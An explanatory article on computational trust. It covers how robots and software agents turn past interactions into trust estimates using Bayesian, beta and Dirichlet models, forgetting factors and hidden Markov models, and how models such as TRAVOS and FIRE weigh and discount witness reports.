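# How artificial agents learn whom to trust from past interactions

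## What does it mean for an artificial agent to trust someone?

Computational trust is a field of computer science that studies how artificial agents, meaning software programs and robots that act on their own, judge the people and machines they depend on. An agent cannot do or check everything itself, so a program might buy computing time from another company's program, or a robot might take directions from a stranger. Some of these partners will be incompetent or dishonest, and the agent usually has to choose one before it can find out which. Most models in the field use past dealings to estimate the probability that a given partner will do what the agent needs, and the agent uses that estimate to decide whom to rely on.

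Martin Buss's group at the Technical University of Munich sent a robot, the Autonomous City Explorer (ACE), to the Marienplatz, a square about 1.5 km away, without a map or GPS. ACE could only stop passers-by and ask them to point the way. According to *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (2009), it arrived about five hours later, after interacting with 38 people. One of them sent it the wrong way. ACE had no way to doubt the advice, so it drove on until it met an obstacle and then asked somebody else.

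The group later worked on that weakness. In *Extraction of Probabilistic Route Information Representations from Human-Robot Dialogs*, Bauer (2010) gave each direction a certainty value, computed from the direction's own probability and the probability of human error, and had the robot compare whole route descriptions. The robot added plausible routes to its representation of the city and could ask again where descriptions conflicted. This method mostly checks statements rather than the people making them, since ACE had no past dealings with the passers-by it met.

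Suppose a delivery robot works the same few streets every day and often asks the same doorman for directions. The robot is the **trustor**, the party that estimates how another will behave in future, and the doorman is the **trustee**, the party whose behaviour it estimates. The doorman is also an **informant** because he tells the robot something about the world. A courier who mentions that the doorman sent her to the wrong entrance last week is a **witness**, because her report is about the doorman's behaviour rather than the streets. The robot's log of what it asked, what the doorman answered and where it ended up is the **interaction history**.

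The robot can learn from the log only because it eventually arrives, or fails to, and so finds out the right answer, which the field calls the ground truth. It must also be able to recognise the doorman tomorrow. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) lists identifying the right person among the things a machine must do before it can trust a human, along with sensing the person and estimating what they intend.

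### Estimating and relying

Computer scientists often borrow their definition of trust from Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 described it as the subjective probability one agent assigns to another performing a particular action, before it can monitor that action and in a setting where the action affects its own. *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations* (Teacy, 2005) describes three consequences of this definition. First, trust is specific to a kind of action. In Teacy's example, we may trust a person to pick up a pen without trusting them to run the country. Second, trust is specific to the trustor, so two robots with different logs can hold different estimates of the same doorman without either being mistaken. Third, trust is needed only until the outcome is known, so a robot that has already found the entrance no longer needs to trust anyone about its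 location.

In everyday speech, "trust" can also mean the act of relying on someone or something. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls this decision trust, distinguishes it from reliability trust, which is an estimate of how reliable the other party is, and illustrates the difference with an old rope. In a fire drill, a person who suspects that the rope might snap refuses to climb down it from a third-floor window. In a real fire, the same person uses the rope. Their estimate of the rope is the same in both cases, but refusing to use it is more dangerous in a real fire.

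With numbers, the difference comes down to a line of arithmetic. Let the robot's **trust estimate** for the doorman, its probability that his directions are right, be 0.9. On an ordinary errand, good directions save 10 minutes and bad ones cost 20, compared with the robot finding its own way. The expected gain from following him is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes,

so the robot should follow. Next day it carries a blood sample that spoils in the heat, and its owner counts a wrong turn as a loss equal to 200 minutes. The expected gain is now 9 − 20 = −11, and the robot should find its own way, although it thinks exactly as well of the doorman as before. In general, with a gain *G* if the trustee comes good and a loss *L* if not, relying pays when the estimate exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). That threshold is about 0.67 for the ordinary errand and 0.95 for the blood sample.

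Falcone and Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang quotes, find expected value too simple a basis for trust. They hold that some losses are intolerable in themselves, so an agent may refuse to depend on someone however small the chance of failure and however large the payoff. An expected-value rule cannot represent this refusal, because if the loss is finite, some probability of success short of certainty always justifies the risk. A designer who wants a robot never to risk a patient's life by relying on a doorman has to add a separate prohibition.

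An estimate of 0.9 is much less certain after ten dealings than after a thousand. This difference doesn't affect the sum above when the robot faces a single forced choice, but it matters if the robot can ask a second person first, because a little more evidence could overturn the less certain estimate.

### What the evidence is about, and where it comes from

A robot that asks for directions may be sent the wrong way by a tourist who doesn't know the city or by a prankster who does. It loses the same 20 minutes either way, but the tourist's failure is one of **competence** (whether the trustee knows the answer or can do the task), while the prankster's is one of **intent** (whether the trustee wants to help or to mislead). The distinction matters for what the robot does next, because the tourist may be reliable on some other question, whereas the prankster's knowledge is no reason to believe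 him on any.

*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) makes much the same distinction between whether a person can do a task and whether they will. The machine has to infer both from behaviour. In the study, 54 people collected products in a simulated supermarket alongside simple artificial agents, while the researchers logged signs of ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the particular partner) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). All three had some bearing on trustworthiness, but the main influence was the participant's playing strategy and weighing of costs and benefits. A person may therefore be unwilling to do a task because it isn't worth the effort, rather than out of malice. The finding is tentative because the researchers had no ground truth for trustworthiness and compared their logs with overall success and participants'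 self-reports.

An agent can draw on its own experience, reports from witnesses, and **reputation**, which is an estimate pooled from the experience of many parties. Its own experience is the most direct evidence, and Jøsang notes that it typically outweighs anything heard second-hand. Trust doesn't always follow reputation. Jøsang points out that one can trust somebody because of a good reputation, or despite a bad one if one has private knowledge that others lack. The agent must also decide how far to trust a witness, since the courier who complains about the doorman may herself be careless or have a grudge.

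When an agent has no other evidence about someone, as at a first meeting, it has to rely on signs such as clothing. Marsh's *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994) opens with a car that has broken down on a motorway. Most drivers would accept help from a stranger in garage overalls with a pick-up truck, but they would question the same stranger first if he wore jeans and drove an old Beetle. However, anyone can buy overalls, and relying on signs lets prejudice in. Lerman and Dover's *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025) gave five language models written descriptions of people they had no history with, and asked for decisions such as how much to lend them or how long to leave them with the children. Over 43,200 simulations, the models responded sensibly to competence and integrity, and more sharply than humans did. Describing a manager as highly competent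 raised the models' average rating by 3.58 points, against 1.57 among human participants. But some models also consistently favoured older and male loan applicants.

### Bayes' rule

Many of these models combine old evidence with new using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for calculating how much an observation should change a belief. The belief is called the **prior** before the observation and the **posterior** after it.

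Suppose the delivery robot meets a new doorman. Experience in other buildings suggests that of every 100 doormen 60 are careful, giving correct directions nine times in ten, and 40 are careless and right only half the time. The prior probability that this one is careful is therefore 60%. His first direction turns out to be wrong. Among 100 such doormen, 6 of the careful ones and 20 of the careless ones would have made that mistake, so the probability that he belongs to the careful group is now 6 out of 26, or 23%. As a formula:

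P(careful | wrong) = P(wrong | careful) × P(careful) / P(wrong) = 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23.

The robot's trust estimate, the probability that the doorman's next direction is right, therefore falls from 74% to 59% after the mistake. On the ordinary errand, where relying on him is worthwhile only above 67%, one wrong answer is enough to change the robot's decision. A correct answer would have moved the estimate much less, from 74% to 79%, because careful and careless doormen differ proportionally more in how often they are wrong than in how often they are right. Each posterior then becomes the prior for the next encounter, so a single current estimate summarizes a long history.

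Abbass and colleagues give the general Bayesian form of trust, in which each partner has a fixed but unknown probability of keeping its commitments, and trust is the expected value of that probability given the outcomes so far. The beta reputation system, which uses counts of good and bad outcomes, is a well-known case. When the partner is a stranger, trust depends largely on the choice of prior. An agent can base the prior on the stranger's group. Jøsang cites a study by Tadelis in which a member of a group inherits an initial reputation from the group as a whole. The agent can also start every newcomer at its own general level of trust, learned from all its past dealings.

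### Where the work comes from

Marsh's thesis was the first sustained attempt to put trust inside an artificial agent. Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, who built groups of cooperating programs, had until then mostly assumed that the programs would behave well towards each other. Marsh thought this would fail outside the laboratory and gave the agent two quantities to compare. Situational trust is how much trust the agent has in a partner for the matter in hand:

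situational trust = utility × importance × general trust in the partner.

The cooperation threshold is how much it needs. In the simpler version, which Marsh also uses in the later textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations*, it is

threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance.

With utility 0.8, importance 0.5 and general trust 0.7, situational trust is 0.28. If the risk is 0.3 and the competence 0.8, the threshold is 0.19 and the agent cooperates. If the risk doubles, the threshold rises to 0.38 and the agent does not cooperate. Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so it doesn't affect the decision, which is odd given how carefully Marsh distinguished it from utility.

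General trust runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1, blind trust, because it involves no consideration of the partner. The agent's temperament decides how it uses its memory: an optimist takes the highest trust value from similar past situations, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average, so three agents with identical histories can reach three different decisions. A distrusted partner in a situation of negative utility gets a positive score because the two negatives multiply to a positive, a problem Marsh acknowledged. A more serious problem is that the result is hard to check. If an agent gives many partners a 0.9 probability of performing, about nine in ten of them should perform, and anyone can count how many do, but a situational trust of 0.28 gives no such definite prediction.

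The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that trust adds nothing to the analysis of economic dealings beyond what reliability, utility and risk already cover. The delivery robot's calculation lends his view some support, since it uses only those three. Jøsang's practical reply is that economic models of risk take the probabilities as given and leave open how to build systems that gather, process and pass on the evidence for them.

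Building such systems became a research field around 2000. In PosoMAS's *Bibliography for Trust and Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems*, the next entry after Marsh is a paper from that year by Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos on detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies, followed by general models and reviews from 2002 and 2004. The demand came from open networks. Teacy was writing for the Grid, a scheme for sharing computers between institutions, where a program has to choose among unfamiliar providers faster than any person could vet them. Developmental psychology contributed a different set of models, which describe how young children choose which informant to believe. *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) brought developmental ideas into robotics with a robot that uses theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want, to estimate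 how trustworthy the people it deals with are.

### Which way the trust runs

Research on human-robot interaction has mostly studied people's trust in robots rather than robots' trust in people. Vinanzi and colleagues found few studies of robots trusting people, and *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) notes the same gap. The larger literature is about what leads people to trust machines. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), for instance, a model's competence increased people's trust in it far more than its warmth did, and most of the increase came between minimal and medium competence.

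Results of that kind do not carry over to a machine's trust in a person. A person's trust is a state of mind that researchers measure mainly through questionnaires after the event, which are little use to a robot in the middle of a task. The delivery robot's trust in the doorman is a number in its memory, and an engineer can read it, test it against what the doorman does next and correct the rule that produced it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call this "artificial trust" and acknowledge that it differs from human trust. Language models are an intermediate case because they store no number labelled as trust. Lerman and Dover had to infer the models' trust largely from the size of the loans and the hours of babysitting that the models proposed.

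## How does an agent turn past successes and failures into a trust estimate?

The delivery robot's calculation assumed that its new doorman was either careful or careless, but real doormen vary by degree. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) lets the chance of a good outcome be any number from 0 to 1, and shows that an agent can still learn about it by keeping just two counts. Jøsang and Ismail designed the method for online marketplaces, where many buyers rate one seller, but the arithmetic is the same for a robot with its own log.

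### From two counts to a probability

Call the doorman's unknown chance of giving correct directions *p*. Before any dealings the robot has no reason to prefer one value of *p* to another, so its prior is flat. Suppose the log then shows *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones. If the chance is *p*, the probability of exactly that run of outcomes is

pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ,

because each good outcome contributes a factor *p* and each bad one a factor 1 − *p*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this expression. Since the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the expression, scaled so that the area under the curve is 1. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. To predict the next outcome, the robot takes the average of *p* over the whole curve, which works out as

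trust estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 come from the flat prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the log. A stranger therefore starts at 1/2, and a single correct answer raises the estimate to 2/3 rather than 1.

In Jøsang and Ismail's example, a partner has produced seven good outcomes and one bad, so the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8. This is the mean of the curve, although they describe it as the most likely value of the chance. The most likely value is where the curve peaks, at 7/8, or 0.875. The mean is the right number for predicting the next outcome because it accounts for every value of *p* that is still possible given the evidence.

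An estimate of 0.8 is above the robot's threshold for the ordinary errand (0.67) but below its threshold for the blood sample (0.95). A doorman who starts with no history and makes no mistakes passes the lower threshold after 2 correct directions and the higher one after 20.

The counts need not be whole numbers. Jøsang and Ismail let a half-satisfactory transaction add 0.5 to each count, and a valuable transaction add more than a trivial one.

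### How certain the estimate is

A doorman who has been right once in two attempts gets an estimate of 2/4, and one who has been right 100 times in 200 gets 101/202. Both estimates equal one half, but the first doorman's beta curve is much wider. It puts 95% of the probability between 0.09 and 0.91, so the robot can tell almost nothing about how reliable he is. For the second doorman, the range is 0.43 to 0.57. One more wrong answer would lower the first estimate to 0.40 but the second only to 0.498.

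*Trust via Evidence Combination* (Wang and Singh, 2007) turns this difference into a single number called certainty, which is half the total area between the beta curve and the flat line that the agent started from. Certainty is 0 when the agent has no evidence and approaches 1 as the curve narrows to a spike. One success in two interactions gives a certainty of 0.19, and 100 in 200 gives about 0.82.

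Wang and Singh's measure also depends on whether the evidence agrees. After four dealings, certainty is 0.54 if all four had the same outcome, 0.35 if they split three to one and 0.29 if they split evenly. An earlier formula of Jøsang's gives 0.80 in every case because it depends only on the amount of evidence. Wang and Singh's measure fits ordinary statistics better, since the beta curve is wider for an even split. Under their measure, new evidence can also make an agent less certain. A bad outcome after three good ones lowers certainty from 0.47 to 0.35.

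If the robot can still ask someone else, the share of the curve on the wrong side of the threshold matters most. After seven good outcomes and one bad, the estimate is 0.8, but the probability that the doorman's true chance is below the 0.67 required for the ordinary errand is still 14%. After 79 good outcomes in 98, the estimate is also 0.8, but that probability is well under 1%.

### The assumption of a constant chance

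The derivation multiplied in the same factor *p* for every good outcome. This assumes that each partner has a single fixed chance of success, as ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) explain in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. Each outcome is an independent draw with that chance, regardless of earlier outcomes or what is at stake.

As a result, the order of events doesn't affect the estimate. A doorman who got his first five directions wrong and the next fifteen right has an estimate of 0.73. Another who got fifteen right and then five wrong, perhaps because the entrance has moved, has the same estimate, though most people would follow only the first doorman's directions.

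The assumption also doesn't account for a seller who is honest in small sales and dishonest in large ones. Giving more weight to valuable transactions helps a little, because many small sales then count for less, but the model still uses a single probability of honesty for sales of every size.

### Forgetting

The usual remedy for changing behaviour is to let old evidence fade. Jøsang and Ismail use a **forgetting factor**, written λ, between 0 and 1. At each new dealing the agent multiplies both counts by λ and then adds the new outcome:

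r ← λr + (1 if the outcome was good, otherwise 0)
s ← λs + (1 if the outcome was bad, otherwise 0).

With λ = 1, all past outcomes count equally, and with λ = 0, only the last one counts. The agent needs only the two current counts to make the update, not a stored history.

Suppose the doorman gives 25 correct directions and then starts getting everything wrong. Without forgetting, the robot follows him through 13 mistakes before its trust estimate for him drops below 0.67. With λ = 0.9, it stops following him after 4.

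The price is a limit on how much the agent can ever know. With λ = 0.9, the latest outcome counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. However long the series, the total never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 outcomes' worth of evidence. For a partner who has never failed, *r* therefore approaches 10 while *s* stays at 0, and the estimate approaches but never exceeds

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 11/12 ≈ 0.917.

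The ceiling exists because real successes fade while the imaginary failure in the prior does not. A robot with this setting will never follow the doorman when it carries a blood sample, even after ten thousand correct directions, because 0.917 is below the 0.95 it needs. Its designer would have to raise λ to about 0.95, and the robot would then take longer to notice a change.

A lower factor makes the agent forget even faster. With λ = 0.5, it keeps at most two outcomes' worth of evidence. In an example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, five successes followed by one failure leave this agent's estimate just under 0.5, while an agent that forgets nothing has an estimate of 0.75.

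Choosing λ is mostly guesswork. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite Buchegger and Le Boudec's suggestion to set it to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of interactions over which the partner's behaviour stays the same. This makes sense because it keeps about *m* outcomes' worth of evidence, but nobody had offered a way to estimate *m*.

### When forgetting helps

ElSalamouny and colleagues calculated the error that remains when an agent uses forgetting to track a partner whose behaviour changes. They modelled the partner as a **hidden Markov model**, which has several states, each with its own chance of success, and moves between them at random with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the outcomes but not the state. For any such partner, their formula gives the long-run average squared difference between the agent's estimate and the true probability that the next outcome will be good.

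Their main example is a partner with four states, whose chances of success are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. They varied the partner's stability, the probability that it stays in the same state from one interaction to the next, and plotted the error for every value of λ.

Forgetting made the trust estimates worse when stability was 0.4 or lower. These partners change the most, and their recent behavior is a poor guide to what they will do next, so the agent does best to learn their long-run average. At a stability of 1 the partner never changes, and forgetting again makes the estimates worse. Between these values forgetting helps, sometimes a great deal. For a stability of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a typical error of 0.33 without forgetting, which is no better than answering "one half" every time. The error falls to 0.25 with λ = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of about 0.19 with λ near 0.6. At a stability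 of 0.99, the best λ is about 0.86.

So forgetting suits partners who change rarely, but the right amount depends on how often they change, which the agent usually doesn't know. The analysis also assumes that partners change at random, so it doesn't cover a partner who chooses when to change, for instance by waiting until the agent trusts it.

ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer that the agent itself use a hidden Markov model to estimate which state the partner is in. In one of their examples, the partner has two states. In the good state, it succeeds 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of leaving the state after each dealing. In the bad state, it succeeds 5% of the time and has a 25% chance of leaving. Good spells therefore last about 100 dealings on average and bad ones about 4. The table compares three agents that deal with this partner, each starting after a long run of successes (100 of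 them for the agent that forgets nothing).

| Agent's method | After the run of successes | After one failure | After a second failure | After one more success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, no forgetting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Beta, λ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The hidden Markov agent treats one failure as probably bad luck, but two in a row as a sign that the state has probably changed. A single success then restores most of its trust, because successes are rare in the bad state. A forgetting factor cannot produce this pattern because it treats every failure alike.

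However, the agent in the table knows the partner's states and all the probabilities in advance, while a real agent would have to learn them from the log. Efficient algorithms for this exist, but the two-state model has four unknown probabilities where the beta model has one, and an agent can learn about bad spells only by experiencing several. If it has met a partner 20 times, it probably has too little data to use anything more complex than the two counts.

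### Graded ratings and recency

Counting successes and failures loses information when outcomes come in degrees. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* has each agent rate every dealing from −1 to +1 on a particular aspect, such as the delivery date or the quality of the goods. Direct trust in a partner is a weighted average of the agent's past ratings of that partner, with more weight on recent ones. A separate reliability score rises with the number of ratings, up to a level that the designer chooses, and is lower the more the ratings vary.

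Sabater and Sierra tested a model that uses only the latest 20 ratings. The trader it rated performed at a level of 2,400 out of 3,000 for 66 dealings and at 720 for the next 134, and the model adjusted to the change quickly. A plain average of all ratings, the method they attribute to Amazon's auctions, would still be about 1,270 after the 200 dealings. Limiting the model to recent ratings has a drawback much like that of a forgetting factor, since the agent never bases its estimate on more than 20 ratings.

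*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) points out a flaw in Regret's suggested formula for the weights. The formula makes each rating's weight proportional to the time at which the agent recorded it, so how strongly the agent favours recent conduct depends on when the clock was started. Ratings from times 1 and 2 get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but ratings from times 100 and 101, which are just as far apart, get almost equal weights of 100/201 and 101/201.

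Their own model, FIRE, draws on several sources of trust, of which direct experience is one. It weights each rating by its age:

weight = e^(−age / T),

where *T* sets the speed of forgetting. If a five-day-old rating should count half as much as a new one, *T* is 5 / ln 2, or about 7.2 days. The main difference from Jøsang and Ismail's factor is that evidence fades with the calendar rather than with the number of dealings. That is preferable if partners change while the agent isn't looking.

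FIRE's trust value is the weighted average of the ratings. It includes no imaginary outcomes, so it isn't capped at 11/12. A partner with perfect ratings scores +1 even after a single interaction, so the agent has to check a separate reliability figure to see how little evidence there is. That figure is the product of two factors, one that rises towards 1 as the total weight of the ratings grows and one that falls as the ratings spread out.

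Huynh and colleagues also objected that Regret's weights stay the same however much time has passed since the ratings. FIRE's trust value doesn't change with time alone either. As a set of ratings ages, all the weights shrink by the same proportion, so the average stays the same. Only the reliability figure falls. This is arguably the right result, because a year without contact gives the robot reason to be less sure of the doorman but not to think worse of him.

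In simulations, agents using FIRE chose among service providers that could give them from −10 to +10 units of benefit per interaction. The agents averaged about 6 in several changing environments and about 4 when providers could switch abruptly from one type of performance to another. Huynh and colleagues credit the recency weights for this adaptability. But the agents also used FIRE's other sources of trust, so the results don't isolate the effect of the weights. The designer must also set *T* and the other parameters by hand, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

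### More than two outcomes

An average rating hides how the outcomes vary. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, kept a separate count for each level of a rating scale and extended the beta formula to match. The Dirichlet distribution does for several outcomes what the beta distribution does for two. With *k* levels, and *R* ratings so far at a given level, the probability that the next outcome falls at that level is

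(R + 2/k) / (total ratings + 2).

With two levels, this is the same as the beta formula. In the paper's example, someone draws eight balls from an urn with replacement and gets six red, one black and one yellow. The probability that the next ball is red is then (6 + 2/3) / 10 = 2/3.

The benefit appears when two partners have the same average rating. On a five-level scale, suppose one partner has received ten middling ratings, and the other has received five of the worst and five of the best. Both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Dirichlet formula gives the first partner an 87% probability of another middling result, and the second a 45% probability of the worst and 45% of the best. A robot carrying a blood sample could accept the first partner's small delays but refuse to risk the worst result with the second.

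More levels mean fewer observations of each. They can also give the prior too much weight. If the agent started with one imaginary outcome at each of 100 levels, 100 identical results in a row would raise the probability of another only to about one half. Jøsang and Haller avoid this by dividing two imaginary outcomes among all the levels, however many there are.

The extended model still has a ceiling when old ratings fade. With five levels and a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of top ratings raises the probability of another to at most 0.867. In one example, Jøsang and Haller removed the ceiling by replacing the prior with the latest score after each period, and the probability rose to 1. But that example had only one agent, whose own record became its prior, so the method counted old evidence again as if it were new, and the probability of 1 rested on only ten ratings' worth of evidence.

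### Learning what a partner is worth

All these methods estimate how a partner will perform and leave the agent to work out what the performance is worth. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, can estimate the worth directly. Tran and Cohen, in *Improving User Satisfaction in Agent-Based Electronic Marketplaces by Reputation Modelling*, built a buyer that keeps an expected value for each combination of product, price and seller. After a purchase it compares what it received with what it expected and corrects the expectation by a fraction of the difference:

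new value = old value + α × (value received − old value).

The fraction α, called the learning rate, starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.1. Once α reaches 0.1, each new purchase multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9, so the buyer forgets at the same rate as a beta model with λ = 0.9.

The buyer also keeps a reputation rating for each seller, between −1 and +1 and starting at 0. Good purchases raise the rating and disappointing ones lower it, and the penalty for a shortfall is three times the reward for a surplus of the same size. The buyer prefers sellers rated 0.5 or higher and picks the one with the best expected value. To learn about the others, it also tries sellers at random, every time at first and later one time in ten.

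Tran and Cohen simulated 160 sellers, a quarter of whom attracted buyers with excellent goods and then sold them almost worthless ones. Over about 5,000 purchases, buyers that learned values alone bought from these cheats 650 times on average. Buyers that also kept reputation ratings did so 160 times, and after about 2,700 purchases the cheats made no further profit from them. Adding ratings therefore improved on value learning alone, but Tran and Cohen didn't test whether the combination beats a simple count of good and bad purchases.

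The method has many more settings than the beta model, including two reputation thresholds, the size of the penalty and the rate at which learning and exploration slow down. Like Marsh's situational trust, its reputation rating is not a probability that anyone could check against results. Once a seller's rating falls to −0.9, the buyer never chooses that seller again, even when exploring, so it cannot find out whether the seller has improved.

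## How should an agent use what others say about a partner?

A robot that has just met a doorman can ask the couriers who already know him. But a courier's report helps only if the courier is reliable, and the robot has to learn that from experience too. It can learn this from its experience with other doormen, because a witness's reliability carries over from one trustee to another. The robot can compare what a courier says about familiar doormen with its own log, then use the result to judge her reports about unfamiliar ones.

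If every witness were reliable, an agent could pool their reports. Jøsang and Ismail do this by adding up everyone's good outcomes and everyone's bad ones. According to *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), the sum is valid only if the trustee behaves the same way towards everyone, the witnesses report truthfully, and they judge outcomes by the same standard as the trustor. The pooled estimate is then exactly what the trustor would have reached by having all those dealings itself. Real markets often break these conditions. For example, a provider may take more care with a valued customer, and a competitor has a reason to report unfairly on the provider.

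### Discounting

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is **discounting**, which gives a report less weight if the agent doesn't fully trust its author. The agent turns the witness's own record into a weight,

t = good / (good + bad + 2).

The weight starts at 0, so a report from a complete stranger counts for nothing. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, give the rule in a compact form. A report of *r* good and *s* bad outcomes becomes

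discounted good = 2*tr* / ((1 − *t*)(*r* + *s*) + 2)
discounted bad = 2*ts* / ((1 − *t*)(*r* + *s*) + 2).

Suppose a courier has a record of eight good reports and no bad ones, so *t* is 0.8. She says a doorman has given her ten correct directions and no wrong ones. The discounted count is 16 / 4 = 4 good outcomes, so the robot's estimate for the doorman is 5/6, or 0.83. If the robot had taken her report at face value, the estimate would have been 11/12, or 0.92.

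The rule also limits how much one witness can contribute. However many outcomes the courier claims, the discounted total stays below 2*t* / (1 − *t*), which is 8 here, so she gains almost nothing by claiming a thousand dealings instead of a hundred.

In the marketplace that Jøsang and Ismail describe, a central service discounts each rating by the rater's reputation as a trader, but a seller who always delivers on time may still lie about competitors. Discounting also leaves the ratio of good to bad outcomes unchanged, so it can only pull an estimate towards one half. A witness who always reported the opposite of the truth would be very informative, but an agent that discounts her reports learns nothing from them.

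### Checking a witness's past reports

In TRAVOS, an agent judges witnesses by how accurate their past reports were, and consults them only when it has too little evidence of its own. The agent first computes the beta estimate from its own dealings. It then computes its confidence, the share of the beta curve's area that lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 58% after seven good outcomes in eight dealings and about 99% after 79 in 98. A robot that requires 95% would ask the couriers after the eight dealings but not after the 98.

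Suppose a courier's report, taken alone, implies an estimate of 0.68. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins, so this report falls in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent looks up the courier's earlier reports in the same bin, whichever doormen they were about, and counts how many of its own later dealings with those doormen went well and how many went badly. It uses these two counts to draw a new beta curve. The share of the area under that curve that lies inside the bin is ρ, the probability that the present report is accurate. The agent needs bins because a witness rarely gives the same figures twice, but their width is a matter of judgement, and very wide bins make almost every witness look accurate.

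The agent then shrinks the report towards the flat curve that stands for no information:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)
adjusted spread = 0.289 + ρ × (reported spread − 0.289).

The spread is the standard deviation, which is 0.289 for the flat curve. Finally, the agent converts the adjusted curve back into counts and pools them with the rest.

This procedure cuts large claims far more than small ones. In an example from the paper, an honest estimate of 0.66 rests on about 800 outcomes. A witness who claims 5,000 good outcomes and 5,000 bad ones would lower it to 0.51 if the agent added the counts. With ρ at 0.5, TRAVOS reduces those 10,000 outcomes to about 9. It would reduce a claim of 200 good outcomes and 200 bad ones to about 7.

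Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that discards outlying reports. A simulated consumer had to estimate the reliability of 101 providers, whose chances of success ranged evenly from 0 to 1. It had no experience of the providers and relied on reports from 20 witnesses. Witnesses who lied reported one minus the true success rate.

When half the witnesses lied, both models were more accurate than a consumer who always answered 0.5. TRAVOS's error fell as the consumer gained experience of the witnesses, while the beta system's stayed the same. When all 20 witnesses lied, both models were less accurate than always answering 0.5, though TRAVOS had the smaller error. The beta system was slightly more accurate than TRAVOS when all the witnesses were honest but imprecise and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. The witnesses' errors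 averaged out to zero in that case, so removing the extreme reports was enough.

In another test, the consumer already had some experience with the providers. When half the witnesses lied and the consumer had dealt with each witness ten times, adding their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than those based on its own experience alone. This harm disappeared with 20 dealings per witness. An agent that has had few dealings with its witnesses may therefore do better not to ask them.

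The check works only for trustees that the agent goes on to deal with. If a courier's false complaint makes the robot avoid a doorman, the robot never finds out that the complaint was false. TRAVOS also assumes that trustees don't change. If a doorman becomes careless in March, a courier who truthfully praised him in February then looks like a liar. Zhang and colleagues simulated a market with 90 buyers and six sellers and scored how well each model told honest advisers from dishonest ones. When sellers were honest at first and dishonest later, TRAVOS's score dropped almost to chance level.

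### Updating trust in a witness

Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, use a simpler record, with one weight per witness. They adapted it from the weighted majority algorithm, a method for combining the predictions of several advisers. Every weight starts at 1. Once the agent has dealt with the trustee itself, it compares the result with what the witness reported, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With the rule's one parameter at its middle value,

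new weight = old weight × (1 − ½ × |report − result|).

If a witness reports 0.9 and the result is 0.1, the agent cuts her weight to 60% of what it was. After five such reports, she has 8% of her original weight left. The agent uses the weight to move part of each report from evidence to uncertainty, much as Jøsang and Ismail use *t*.

In Yu and Singh's simulation of 100 agents, 10 reported the opposite of what they had found and 20 exaggerated slightly. The average error in the agents' estimates was 0.31 at the start, about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. One agent asked for advice in each round, so 8,000 rounds is about 80 requests per agent. Consulting more witnesses made much less difference, with an error after 5,000 rounds of 0.20 for one witness and 0.17 for six.

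The rule has two drawbacks. A new witness starts with full weight, so her first lies count in full. Weights also never rise, so a witness who was careless for a while cannot win back the agent's trust.

Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, let trust in a witness go up as well as down. Each report that the agent can check adds a fraction *q* to the witness's good count and 1 − *q* to her bad count, where

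q = 1 − √(error² + variance).

The error is the difference between the mean of the report's beta curve and the success rate the agent has seen, and the variance is that of the same curve. Suppose the agent has seen 800 good outcomes and 200 bad, and the witness reported 19 good and 6 bad. Her curve has a mean of 0.74, close to the 0.80 the agent has seen, and *q* is 0.90. The agent then multiplies both additions by the certainty of the report and the certainty of its own experience, using the measure Wang and Singh introduced earlier. A witness who admits to knowing little therefore loses little trust if she is wrong.

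In one simulation, a client relied on two witnesses to judge a provider who succeeded 90% of the time. When one witness turned malicious, the client's estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.71, then recovered to 0.88 in about five steps. If each step included 50 of the client's own dealings with the provider, as in a companion experiment, the client had seen enough by then to judge the provider without any witnesses.

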